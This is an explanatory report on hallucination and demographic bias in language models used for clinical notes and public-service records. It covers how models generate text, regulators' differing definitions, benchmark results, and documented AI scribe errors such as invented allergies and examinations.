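# Hallucination and bias in language models used in medicine and public services: harms and regulation

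## Language models in clinics and public offices, and who regulates them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known services that run on such models. In recent years, hospitals, councils, police forces and ministries have started using them to write routine documents such as clinical notes, case summaries and letters, and to answer questions from staff and the public. Most of the text is usable, but some contains hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the source material. Some also shows demographic bias, a systematic difference in output linked to a person's sex, race, age, accent or similar trait without a sound reason. An official who never saw the original conversation may later act on such errors in a medical record, asylum file or police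 report.

### How a language model produces text

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they have the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in huge quantities of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. By the end, the model can calculate a probability for every token that might follow any passage. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and answer questions, largely by rewarding responses that people or automatic graders score well.

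The software writes an answer one token at a time. It gives the model the prompt, picks a token using the probabilities the model calculates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose a draft note so far ends with "the patient takes 5 mg of". Several drug names fit the grammar and the dose, and the model assigns each a probability. If the recording was inaudible at that moment, the software still adds a drug name, and the sentence reads as smoothly as it would have with a clear recording. Nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against the facts. Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on the problem in February 2025. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* also explains that the method produces plausible text with no guarantee of accuracy.

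The same prompt can also produce different answers. Most products pick each token partly at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, and a different token early on changes the context for everything after it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

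Their paper offers a theory of why this happens, and part of it is a proof. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half errors, and sort it using only the model's own probabilities: anything above a set threshold counts as valid. The proof ties the model's rate of false output (err) to its failure rate at this sorting task (err_iiv, for "is it valid"):

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

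Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. Both are small in the cases that matter. For a birthday, the ratio is 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. Where the data hold no pattern to learn, attempts to sort valid statements from errors often fail, so false output must be common too. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, for example, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

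The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and post-training could in principle push a model towards that reply when its probabilities are low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They want the scoring of the main tests changed, and doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help much.

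Much of what goes into a case file, such as a patient's dose or a child's address, follows no pattern that a model could have learned, so it has to come from the source. Supplying the source helps, but models also contradict text they are given. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

### How far newer models have reduced false output

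False output has fallen a good deal since those trials. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions in fields including health and law. It scores them from −100 to 100, subtracting wrong answers from right ones without penalizing refusals. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a score of 67 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of all the questions correctly. The true gain is probably larger, since the newer version of the test omits questions that had become too easy.

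Those two figures also imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. These make up more than half of the questions it did not get right, and it could have declined to answer them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a false answer on only 4% of the questions it did not get right, the lowest rate on the list. This measure can mislead, however, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero.

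Developers' own figures show a similar trend but are harder to check. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, against 12.2% for its predecessor. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the two numbers changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed back. Two Stanford researchers told her that the technical document published with the model did not give the number of test items.

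Language models have had mixed results on tests of medical tasks. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a set of conversations about stroke care, OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations and GPT-5 produced two in October 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 produced none, but two of the models that a hospital could run on its own computers, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, still produced two each. Reading paper prescriptions is harder for models. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) had models transcribe Indian outpatient prescriptions, and GPT-5.6 fabricated about three items per run, including an average of one about a medicine. Most of the medicine errors were in the generic name, which is never printed on the prescription, so the model had to supply it from memory.

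An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in total, the same five averaged 86%.

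These percentages do not apply directly to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and no question tested whether a model invents facts in a record. Two of their findings are still relevant to records. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that made this question different. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so running a prompt again and comparing the answers would not expose those errors.

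### From base model to product

Hospitals and councils usually buy a product built on a general-purpose model, which this report calls the base model. (Kalai and colleagues use the term only for a model that has been pretrained and not trained further.) The supplier, the company that makes or sells the product, adds standing instructions, filters, a user interface and often speech recognition or a library of trusted documents. It also declares the product's intended purpose, which largely decides whether the law treats the product as a medical device. The hospital or council that uses the product is the deployer.

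These additions can change the error rate more than a new base model does. AutoMedica, a British company, built SmartGuideline to answer clinicians' questions from national clinical guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches passages from the guidelines and the model then answers from them with citations. As part of the MHRA's pilot programme, reviewers compared it with plain GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Six of GPT-4o's 80 answers (7.5%) contained a false statement that could have affected a clinical decision, compared with none of SmartGuideline's 333. However, SmartGuideline wrongly replied 35 times (10.5%) that it lacked the information, which GPT-4o never did. AutoMedica had set its guardrails against invention so strictly that they also blocked good answers, and it later revised the product to reduce these omissions.

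A benchmark score for GPT or Claude is weak evidence of how a particular scribe or advice tool will perform. The supplier may be running an older or cheaper model than the one tested, and it can change the model without any visible change to the product. Participants in the MHRA workshop asked for version control and continuous monitoring partly for this reason. They also worried about products that fall back on the base model's general knowledge and answer questions outside their intended purpose.

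### What clinics and offices use them for

The most widespread product is probably the AI scribe, which records a conversation and drafts a note, summary or letter from it. Doctors use scribes in consultations, and social workers use them for home visits and assessments. Some American police forces use a similar tool that drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. Other tools condense long files, such as hospital records or asylum interviews, or draft discharge instructions and replies to complaints. Professionals use question-answering tools like SmartGuideline to look up guidance, law or policy.

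Chatbots deal with patients and citizens directly. Some English GP surgeries take bookings through an AI receptionist on WhatsApp, and patients told the watchdog Healthwatch England that it had closed their requests without giving them an appointment. Many people skip the official service and ask a general chatbot instead. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (January 2026) cites an estimate that 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week.

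The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US physicians in early 2026, and its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Accounts of the survey differ. The trade outlet TechTarget gives 72%, from a larger sample, and *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes the 81% as "awareness or use". The breakdown by task is more relevant here. According to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 30% use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

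*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's patient record software had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. Epic's customers made up 42.4% of the roughly 6,500 hospitals in the sample, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*, so these adopters were a little over a quarter of the sample. That share leaves out any hospitals that use scribes with other record systems. In Australia, more than 40% of doctors use scribes, according to the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, cited in Cullen's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026).

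### Who can intervene

Several kinds of body share the power to regulate language models in clinics and public offices, and the details vary by country. The main example here is Britain.

Medical device regulators, such as the MHRA and the US Food and Drug Administration, have the most power over suppliers. They can demand safety evidence, restrict or stop sales and order a recall. British law requires a device's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, although, according to the MHRA report, the present rules were not written with generative AI in mind. These regulators have no such power over a product that is not legally a device. Australia's regulator, for example, counts a scribe as a device only if it offers diagnostic advice, according to Cullen. Device regulators also do not supervise how doctors treat patients.

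Data protection authorities can order an organisation to correct or erase personal data or to stop using it. They can also impose fines, in Britain up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They cannot award compensation, and a tool that gives bad general advice without handling anyone's personal data is outside their remit. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination, require an organisation to draw up a plan to end it, and go to court to enforce that plan, but it cannot impose fines.

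Professional regulators can bring proceedings to have a doctor, nurse or lawyer suspended or struck off for signing a false record or citing an invented case, but they have no authority over the company that wrote the software. Courts have authority over almost everyone. They can award damages, quash unlawful decisions by public bodies and penalise lawyers who file fictitious citations, but they have to wait for a case, which usually comes after the harm has happened.

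Procurement agencies act earlier, by setting the terms on which public bodies buy. They can drop a supplier that breaks those terms, but they cannot stop it selling to anyone else. Some terms rest largely on trust. Healthwatch notes that the 19 companies on NHS England's first register of scribe suppliers, published in January 2026, had certified themselves. Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office, can demand a department's papers and publish what they find, but their recommendations do not bind the department.

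If an AI scribe that is not legally a medical device writes a false allergy into a patient's notes, the data protection authority can order the hospital to correct the entry. The doctor's regulator can ask why the doctor signed it, and a court can award the patient compensation if the error causes harm, but none of these would ordinarily take the scribe off the market.

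## How regulators define hallucination and bias

Regulators have no agreed definition of hallucination or bias, and most official wording comes from non-binding documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for voluntary use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) for discussion by an advisory committee and states that it is not guidance. The UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) describes its workshop report as an overview of findings, not a formal policy position. Suppliers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as hallucination or bias.

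### Official definitions of hallucination

NIST prefers the word "confabulation", which it defines as confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users. A footnote says commenters objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. Doctors also use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient sincerely believes. NIST's fuller entry adds output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. A discharge letter that gives the left knee in one paragraph and the right knee in the next therefore contains a confabulation, whichever knee it was. Because the definition says "confidently", a strict reader could exclude a hedged statement, such as a note that a patient "may be taking warfarin" with no basis in the consultation.

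The FDA took its definition from a draft of the NIST document. The FDA's definition covers erroneous or false content that a model generates to fulfil a user's prompt, but does not mention divergence from the input, as NIST's does. Under the FDA's definition, a true statement is not a hallucination even if nobody made it in the consultation. NIST's wording may change, because NIST (2026) has released a draft successor to the parent framework for public comment.

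The MHRA report describes hallucinations as plausible-sounding inaccuracies, but a diagram in the report also includes nonsensical output, alongside factual inaccuracies and fabricated content. A single count of all three would be hard to interpret, because a doctor will notice a garbled sentence at once but may never notice a wrong dose. Grading hallucinations by severity makes the count easier to interpret. In the test of SmartGuideline, reviewers called a hallucination major if it could have affected a clinical decision, and minor otherwise. They counted omissions separately, and only when the product wrongly withheld an answer. A test of an AI scribe would need a broader definition of omission that covers symptoms left out of its notes.

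The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) as guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images or sound as well as text. In it, the WHO warns of "false, inaccurate, biased, or incomplete statements", according to the trade magazine For The Record. The list groups bias and omission with falsehood. It is a sensible warning to governments, but a tester would still have to decide what makes a statement incomplete.

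Data protection authorities treat a false statement about an identifiable person as inaccurate personal data, whether a model or a doctor wrote it, so they do not need a special term for hallucination. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 counts data as inaccurate if it is incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact, and "misleading" could cover some notes in which every sentence is true. NIST takes a similar view in its entry on privacy, where it warns that a model's wrong guesses about a person can contribute to adverse decisions.

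| | False statement | True, but not in the source | Omission | Wrong emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | Yes, if it diverges from the input | Not named | Not named |
| FDA | Yes | No | Not named | Not named |
| MHRA workshop | Yes | If outside the product's scope or training data | Separate count | Not named |
| WHO | Yes | Not named | Yes, as "incomplete" | Not named |
| British data protection law | Yes, if about a person | No | If the record misleads | If the record misleads |

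### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers often divide hallucinations into errors of factuality, which conflict with real-world facts, and errors of faithfulness, which conflict with the source or the instructions. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), an audit of medical chatbots, classifies false, outdated and unverifiable content as factuality errors, and contradictions of the user's prompt and deviations from it as faithfulness errors. It also counts incomplete and irrelevant answers as hallucinations, so its definition is broader than NIST's or the FDA's.

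A statement can be faithful to its source but false, or true but unfaithful. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 50 mg of a drug, but the box at home is labelled 25 mg. If an AI scribe writes 50 mg, the record is faithful to what she said but false. A scribe that writes 25 mg because that is the usual dose is unfaithful, even though the record happens to be true. Faithfulness is the better standard for a scribe because it can't check the box and the doctor needs to know what the patient said. A tool that answers questions from a library of guidelines has to be both faithful and accurate, because the library may be out of date.

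Participants in the MHRA workshop used "faithfulness hallucination" in an unusual way, to mean output that is factually accurate but outside the product's intended scope or training data. For example, a doctor might ask a tool like SmartGuideline about a condition that the guidelines do not cover, and it might answer correctly from the base model's general knowledge. The answer may well be useful, but no regulator has assessed the base model as a medical device. The participants thought such errors especially difficult to identify, and fact-checking the answer would not reveal them because the answer is correct.

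### One note under three definitions

An invented consultation shows how much the count can vary. A woman tells her doctor that she has been breathless on the stairs for two weeks, which frightens her, and that her ankles swell in the evening. She takes Istin, a brand of the blood pressure drug amlodipine. She mentions fainting on Tuesday. The doctor listens to her chest and says it is clear, reads out her blood pressure, orders a blood test and asks her to come back in a week. The doctor suspects heart failure but does not say so.

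Five of the ten statements in the AI scribe's draft (those about the ankles, the chest, the blood pressure, the test and the return visit) repeat what someone said and would not count as hallucinations under any definition. The other five are harder to classify.

| Statement in the draft | What happened | False content only | Anything not explicitly stated | Anything neither stated nor reasonably inferred |
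|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exertional dyspnoea for two weeks | She said she was breathless on the stairs | No | Yes | No |
| Takes amlodipine | She said Istin | No | Yes | No |
| Suspected heart failure | The doctor thought it but did not say it | No | Yes | No |
| Never smoked | Nobody asked; it is true | No | Yes | Yes |
| No drug allergies | Nobody asked; she is allergic to penicillin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
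| Hallucinations out of ten | | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The same draft has a hallucination rate of 10% under the FDA's wording, but under NIST's the rate could be 20% or 50%, depending on how a tester reads "diverge". The draft also leaves out the fainting, probably the most urgent thing she said, and opens with the ankles when she was more worried about her breathing, but neither fault changes any of the three rates.

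Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, found a gap of similar size in a real test. They work for Augnito, a supplier of clinical documentation software. They had a language model write a note from each of 100 anonymised consultations, then had a model judge the notes. When told to flag any claim that nobody had explicitly stated, the judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average. When its instructions allowed for clinical reasoning, it flagged 9.1% in the same notes. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

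The more lenient judge searches the consultation for a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase of each claim, with help from databases of medical terms and drug names. If it finds none, it checks whether the claim is a reasonable inference or a standard summary phrase, and counts it as a hallucination only if it is neither. The judge must still flag a medicine, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the source, a diagnosis that the symptoms do not support, a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, and any contradiction.

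Vachhani and colleagues are surely right that the literal rule is too strict. No doctor would call "amlodipine" an invention because the patient said "Istin". Their evidence for the replacement rule is weaker. The judge and the human annotators have similar averages, but they could still be flagging different claims. The team also changed the instructions and added the databases at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. A lower measured rate also benefits a company that sells this kind of software.

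Their worked example shows that "reasonable inference" can let in unsupported statements. The judge accepted "in no acute distress", citing normal vital signs, but nobody in the printed consultation mentions vital signs. It also accepted advice to consider referral to a specialist, which the doctor never gave. The sample note records about fifteen years of smoking as a "15 pack-year history", which is correct only if the patient smoked a pack a day.

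The heart failure line in the invented draft raises a similar problem. The doctor might instead have suspected amlodipine, which often makes ankles swell. The lenient rule would allow the line either way, because a clinician could reasonably reach that conclusion. But the next doctor to open the file will assume that this doctor did reach it.

### Three kinds of demographic bias

The FDA glossary follows an international standard in defining bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. "Treatment" includes perception, representation, prediction and decisions. This definition covers almost any difference, including justified ones, such as warning only patients who could be pregnant about a drug that harms a fetus. NIST uses the narrower term "harmful bias", which includes performance gaps between groups or languages and the amplification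 of existing social biases. WHO's warning is partly about causes, namely training data with biases relating to race, ethnicity, ancestry, sex, gender identity or age, according to The Star's *WHO weighs up AI risks and benefits for healthcare* (2024).

In clinics and public offices, demographic bias can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

Unequal accuracy means the product makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. For example, an AI scribe might make more errors transcribing patients with a strong regional accent, and so put more false statements in their notes. To detect this, a tester needs recordings of people from each group and a correct version of each conversation to compare with the scribe's drafts.

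A tool makes unequal recommendations when its advice differs between groups, for example when it suggests hospital for a man and rest for a woman who describes the same chest pain. The usual check is a counterfactual test, which changes only the stated sex, race or other group in a case. It works well on typed text but would miss the scribe's trouble with accents, because changing the accent named in a transcript does not change how the speaker sounds.

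Stereotyped wording can appear in a note that is accurate and recommends the right treatment. For example, a model might write that a man "reports" pain but that a woman is "anxious about" it. NIST treats stereotyped output as a representational harm. Its main examples are image generators that show too few women, people from racial minorities and disabled people when asked for pictures of doctors, lawyers or judges. To detect stereotyping in written records, a tester has to compare word choice across many notes, since "anxious" may be a fair description of any one patient.

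Whether a gap between groups counts as a harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that doctors typing their own notes make eight errors per hundred statements for every group of patients, and an AI scribe cuts this to two for most patients and six for those with a strong accent. Everyone's records are more accurate than before, but patients with a strong accent now have three times as many errors as the rest. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people disagree about when such a disparity is a harm, and it chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all. This avoids the disagreement, but a supplier that used the same test to define harm could ignore the gap in this example, because no group is worse off than before.

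NIST pairs harmful bias with "homogenization", meaning output that is too uniform. Many products may use the same base model, so a skew in that model can affect all of them. A hospital that switched AI scribes to avoid a bias might find the same bias in the new product.

### "Unbiased" in US federal procurement

US federal agencies now use "unbiased" in a different sense when they buy language models. An executive order of July 2025 set out two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget director's memorandum on how to apply them, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. It does not mention race, sex, age or disability, but it says some tests will need to compare performance across languages.

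Truth-seeking concerns hallucination more than demographic bias. It requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. An AI scribe that fills in a drug name where the recording was inaudible would not meet this requirement. A supplier could meet both principles, and truthfully tell an agency that its model is unbiased as the principles define it, without checking whether the model makes more transcription errors for some patients than for others. The administration has also withdrawn older guidance on AI bias. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the guidance was among more than 100 Education Department documents scrapped.

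### What suppliers test and advertise

What a supplier has to test depends largely on how hallucination is defined. If only false content counts, reviewers can check each statement against reference books and the patient's file. If unsupported content counts too, they need the recording or a reliable transcript. Omissions take more work to check, because someone must first list what a good note should contain. A supplier that counts only hallucinations can skip that work, and it can also lower its hallucination rate by making the product output less, as AutoMedica's first guardrails for SmartGuideline did.

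The definition of hallucination also changes the rate a supplier can advertise. Some participants in the MHRA workshop wanted limits on hallucination rates, which a regulator could set before approval. Under a 10% limit, the notes in the Augnito study would pass by the lenient rule (9.1%) but fail by the literal rule (35.2%) and by the human annotators' count (10.4%).

Automatic scoring has the same weakness, because a supplier that could choose its measure and pass mark after seeing the scores could easily find a flattering result. Ogundoyin and colleagues put a clinical question five times to each of 1,500 medical chatbots from OpenAI's store. Between 70% and 75% of the chatbots reached 0.8 on a measure of factual accuracy, but only 41% reached the chosen mark on a measure of similarity in meaning, and 37% on another automatic text score.

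The hallucination rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose that 2% of the statements an AI scribe writes are hallucinations and that a typical note contains 50 statements, for an average of one hallucination per note. If the errors fall independently, about 64% of notes contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The supplier can advertise that 98% of statements are free of hallucinations, while a doctor who signs 20 notes a day should expect about 13 of them to contain at least one.

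## How false statements enter medical notes

An AI scribe records a conversation, converts the sound to text, labels the speakers, and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a draft medical note. A clinician checks and signs the draft, a record system files it, and staff and other software copy from it into later letters and summaries. Each step can introduce a false statement, and later steps often pass on earlier errors.

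*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. In one, the doctor asks a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer is inaudible on the recording, but one scribe's note lists an aspirin allergy. Doctors normally give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so in a real patient's record that entry could lead a hospital to withhold it. The test involved no real patients and ended with the draft note, but a real note would have been signed, filed and probably used in a referral letter.

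### From sound to transcript

A microphone misses anything the patient does not say aloud, such as pointing to a painful knee. Seuren, Williams and Cresswell (2026) reviewed 27 articles on AI scribes and found that the tools can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state. Patients may also hold back about drug use, domestic abuse or mental health when they know that software is recording them, so a note can accurately record what was said and still lack relevant information.

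Background noise seems to harm AI scribes' notes more than clinicians' notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a scribe or a clinician had written them. One visit, about back pain, had background noise. The clinicians' notes on it averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' notes 20.3, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The clinicians worked from the same recording, so most of the speech must have been intelligible.

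Speech recognition software picks the most probable words to fit the sound, and it often gets rare words such as drug names wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of a scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic, gives two examples. The software transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Any doctor would notice those errors, but a substitution that makes medical sense is more dangerous. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, and a patient's ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.

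Some speech models also write sentences that match no sound in the recording. OpenAI's Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that this happened more often when the speaker left long pauses. They tested Whisper as it was in 2023, so their figure is now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies tend to test complete scribe systems, and unclear audio still leads to invented facts. When a patient's name was inaudible, for example, one of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' tests called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A test of the finished note can't show whether the speech software or the language model supplied that name. Fox and colleagues did not count how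 often a scribe correctly marked a gap as unknown.

The software then has to work out who said what, which is harder with several people in the room. If a woman who has come with her father mentions that she takes warfarin, the software can attribute her words to him and add warfarin to his medication list. Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). Of the 141 who used scribes, 38% reported more errors in consultations with several patients or carers present, and 31% reported more errors with patients whose main language was not English.

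A language model can also mix people up even when every speaker label is right. One scribe in Fox and colleagues' tests recorded a maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which could change a doctor's estimate of the patient's own risk. According to another note, the doctor explained the risks of aspirin, but the doctor had only asked whether a previous doctor had done so. At the cardiology clinic, a patient described past cancer treatment and the scribe drafted "Advice: continue chemotherapy", as if the cardiologist had said it.

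### From transcript to note

A transcript only has to be faithful to what people said. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that writing a note also takes judgement about what is relevant and what is safe to leave out.

Many of the errors that Fox and colleagues found involve something that was said in the consultation, but the note misstates whether it was considered, planned or done. In one consultation, reception still has to arrange a heart tracing (an ECG), but the note records it as done in clinic that day. In another, a choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions. In a third, the doctor proposes a thumb splint (a spica), immediately says "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" and chooses a wrist brace instead, but two of the three scribes record the splint as fitted. Because the splint is mentioned in the transcript, a check that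 only searched for words missing from the transcript would not catch this error.

Scribes also make errors by filling in parts of the note that the conversation didn't cover. Two scribes wrote up physical examinations for ten consultations in which no examination took place. In one telephone call, the doctor says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. The note still has an examination section describing the patient's rash. Medical notes usually have such a section, and the patient's own description was probably the closest material available. Anyone who reads the note later will assume that the doctor saw the rash.

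The scribes also made serious omissions in the same tests. One repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis across 22 consultations. In one of these, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice without the diagnosis. Another scribe halved a dose of paracetamol, writing "500mg up to four times daily" when the doctor had specified up to two 500 mg tablets each time.

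Patients have found similar errors in NHS records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several that Healthwatch England collected in 2026. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning the test found none of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", which reversed the result. The word could have been lost in transcription or in summarising. In other cases, scribes replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one and left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

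The Next Web is too generous in arguing that these were transcription errors and that no hallucinated fact misled anyone. A record of demyelination in a patient without it is a false statement, which makes it a hallucination under most of the official definitions, whichever program caused it. One scribe also seems to have invented an instruction, recording that a doctor told a patient to continue taking Prozac when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

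*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial of an AI scribe in which 47% of the hospital staff who answered a survey reported seeing hallucinations. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure readings, living arrangements and smoking status. A fifth of those who had seen them said hallucinations were frequent, and one doctor complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

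### Sign-off and filing

A clinician has to approve the draft before it enters the record. The doctor in the chest pain consultation presumably heard the patient's answer, and could delete the aspirin allergy if they read that line and remembered the answer. Catching the error gets harder when the doctor leaves a day's notes until the evening. The Edinburgh review found reports of clinicians who later did not recognise their own notes.

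In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 57% of GPs who used scribes corrected the drafts often or almost always, and 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documents. Most considered the errors insignificant to moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical. These answers cover only errors the doctors noticed. Omissions are especially easy to miss because every sentence on the page may be correct.

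Fluent text may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. NYU Langone Health in New York tried using an AI tool to draft summaries of 100 hospital stays. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

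Patients are sometimes the first to notice errors in their notes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from members of the public. In one, a healthcare professional found a misdiagnosis in their own patient summary. Staff eventually corrected the misdiagnosis and called it a typo. A patient without medical training might not have recognised it. The stories include several errors that a clinician had already missed, but they cannot be used to estimate an error rate because people who volunteer a story are not a representative sample.

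An error can reach the record even after a reviewer has caught it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for a member of staff to approve.

The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary left out the tonsillitis and recorded chest pain, probable angina from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. The address reads like placeholder text, so the model may have had no real letter to summarise. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted the mistake and started to correct the summary, but was distracted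 and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error.

Once a diagnosis is on file, other parts of the health service act on it. The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diabetes entry. An aspirin allergy on file would typically trigger a warning whenever a doctor tried to prescribe the drug. The man discovered the error because a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test and they looked through his notes together. If the false entry had been an old operation or a family illness, it might not have prompted a letter.

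### Copying into later records

Doctors reuse a lot of text from earlier notes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records, which found that duplicated text made up 54% to 78% of successive notes. A false allergy can spread this way from a clinic note to a referral letter and then into a hospital's own notes. Correcting the first note does not correct the copies. A doctor who finds the same allergy in three places may also take the repetition as confirmation, even though all three entries come from one error.

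Language models now do some of this copying, and they don't reliably detect false statements in the text they are given. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries and tested nine models on them, according to the trade outlet HIT Consultant. One altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is unsafe. Several models repeated this advice as ordinary medical guidance.

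Bodanki and colleagues (August 2026) evaluated a summarising tool built into Epic's patient record software at a health system with seven hospitals. The tool works from existing notes, not from a recording. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. It also reports that when the researchers generated summaries a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

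The 11.79% figure is uncertain because it depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers checked the detector against doctors' judgements on only five summaries, containing 295 statements. The two agreed on 96.95% of the statements and disagreed on about nine. If the disagreement rate was the same in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all hallucinations the detector had missed.

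The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. A good summary may not need most of a hospital record, since so much of it is repeated. But the tool could use a note containing an error and skip the later note that corrected it.

### How often notes contain errors

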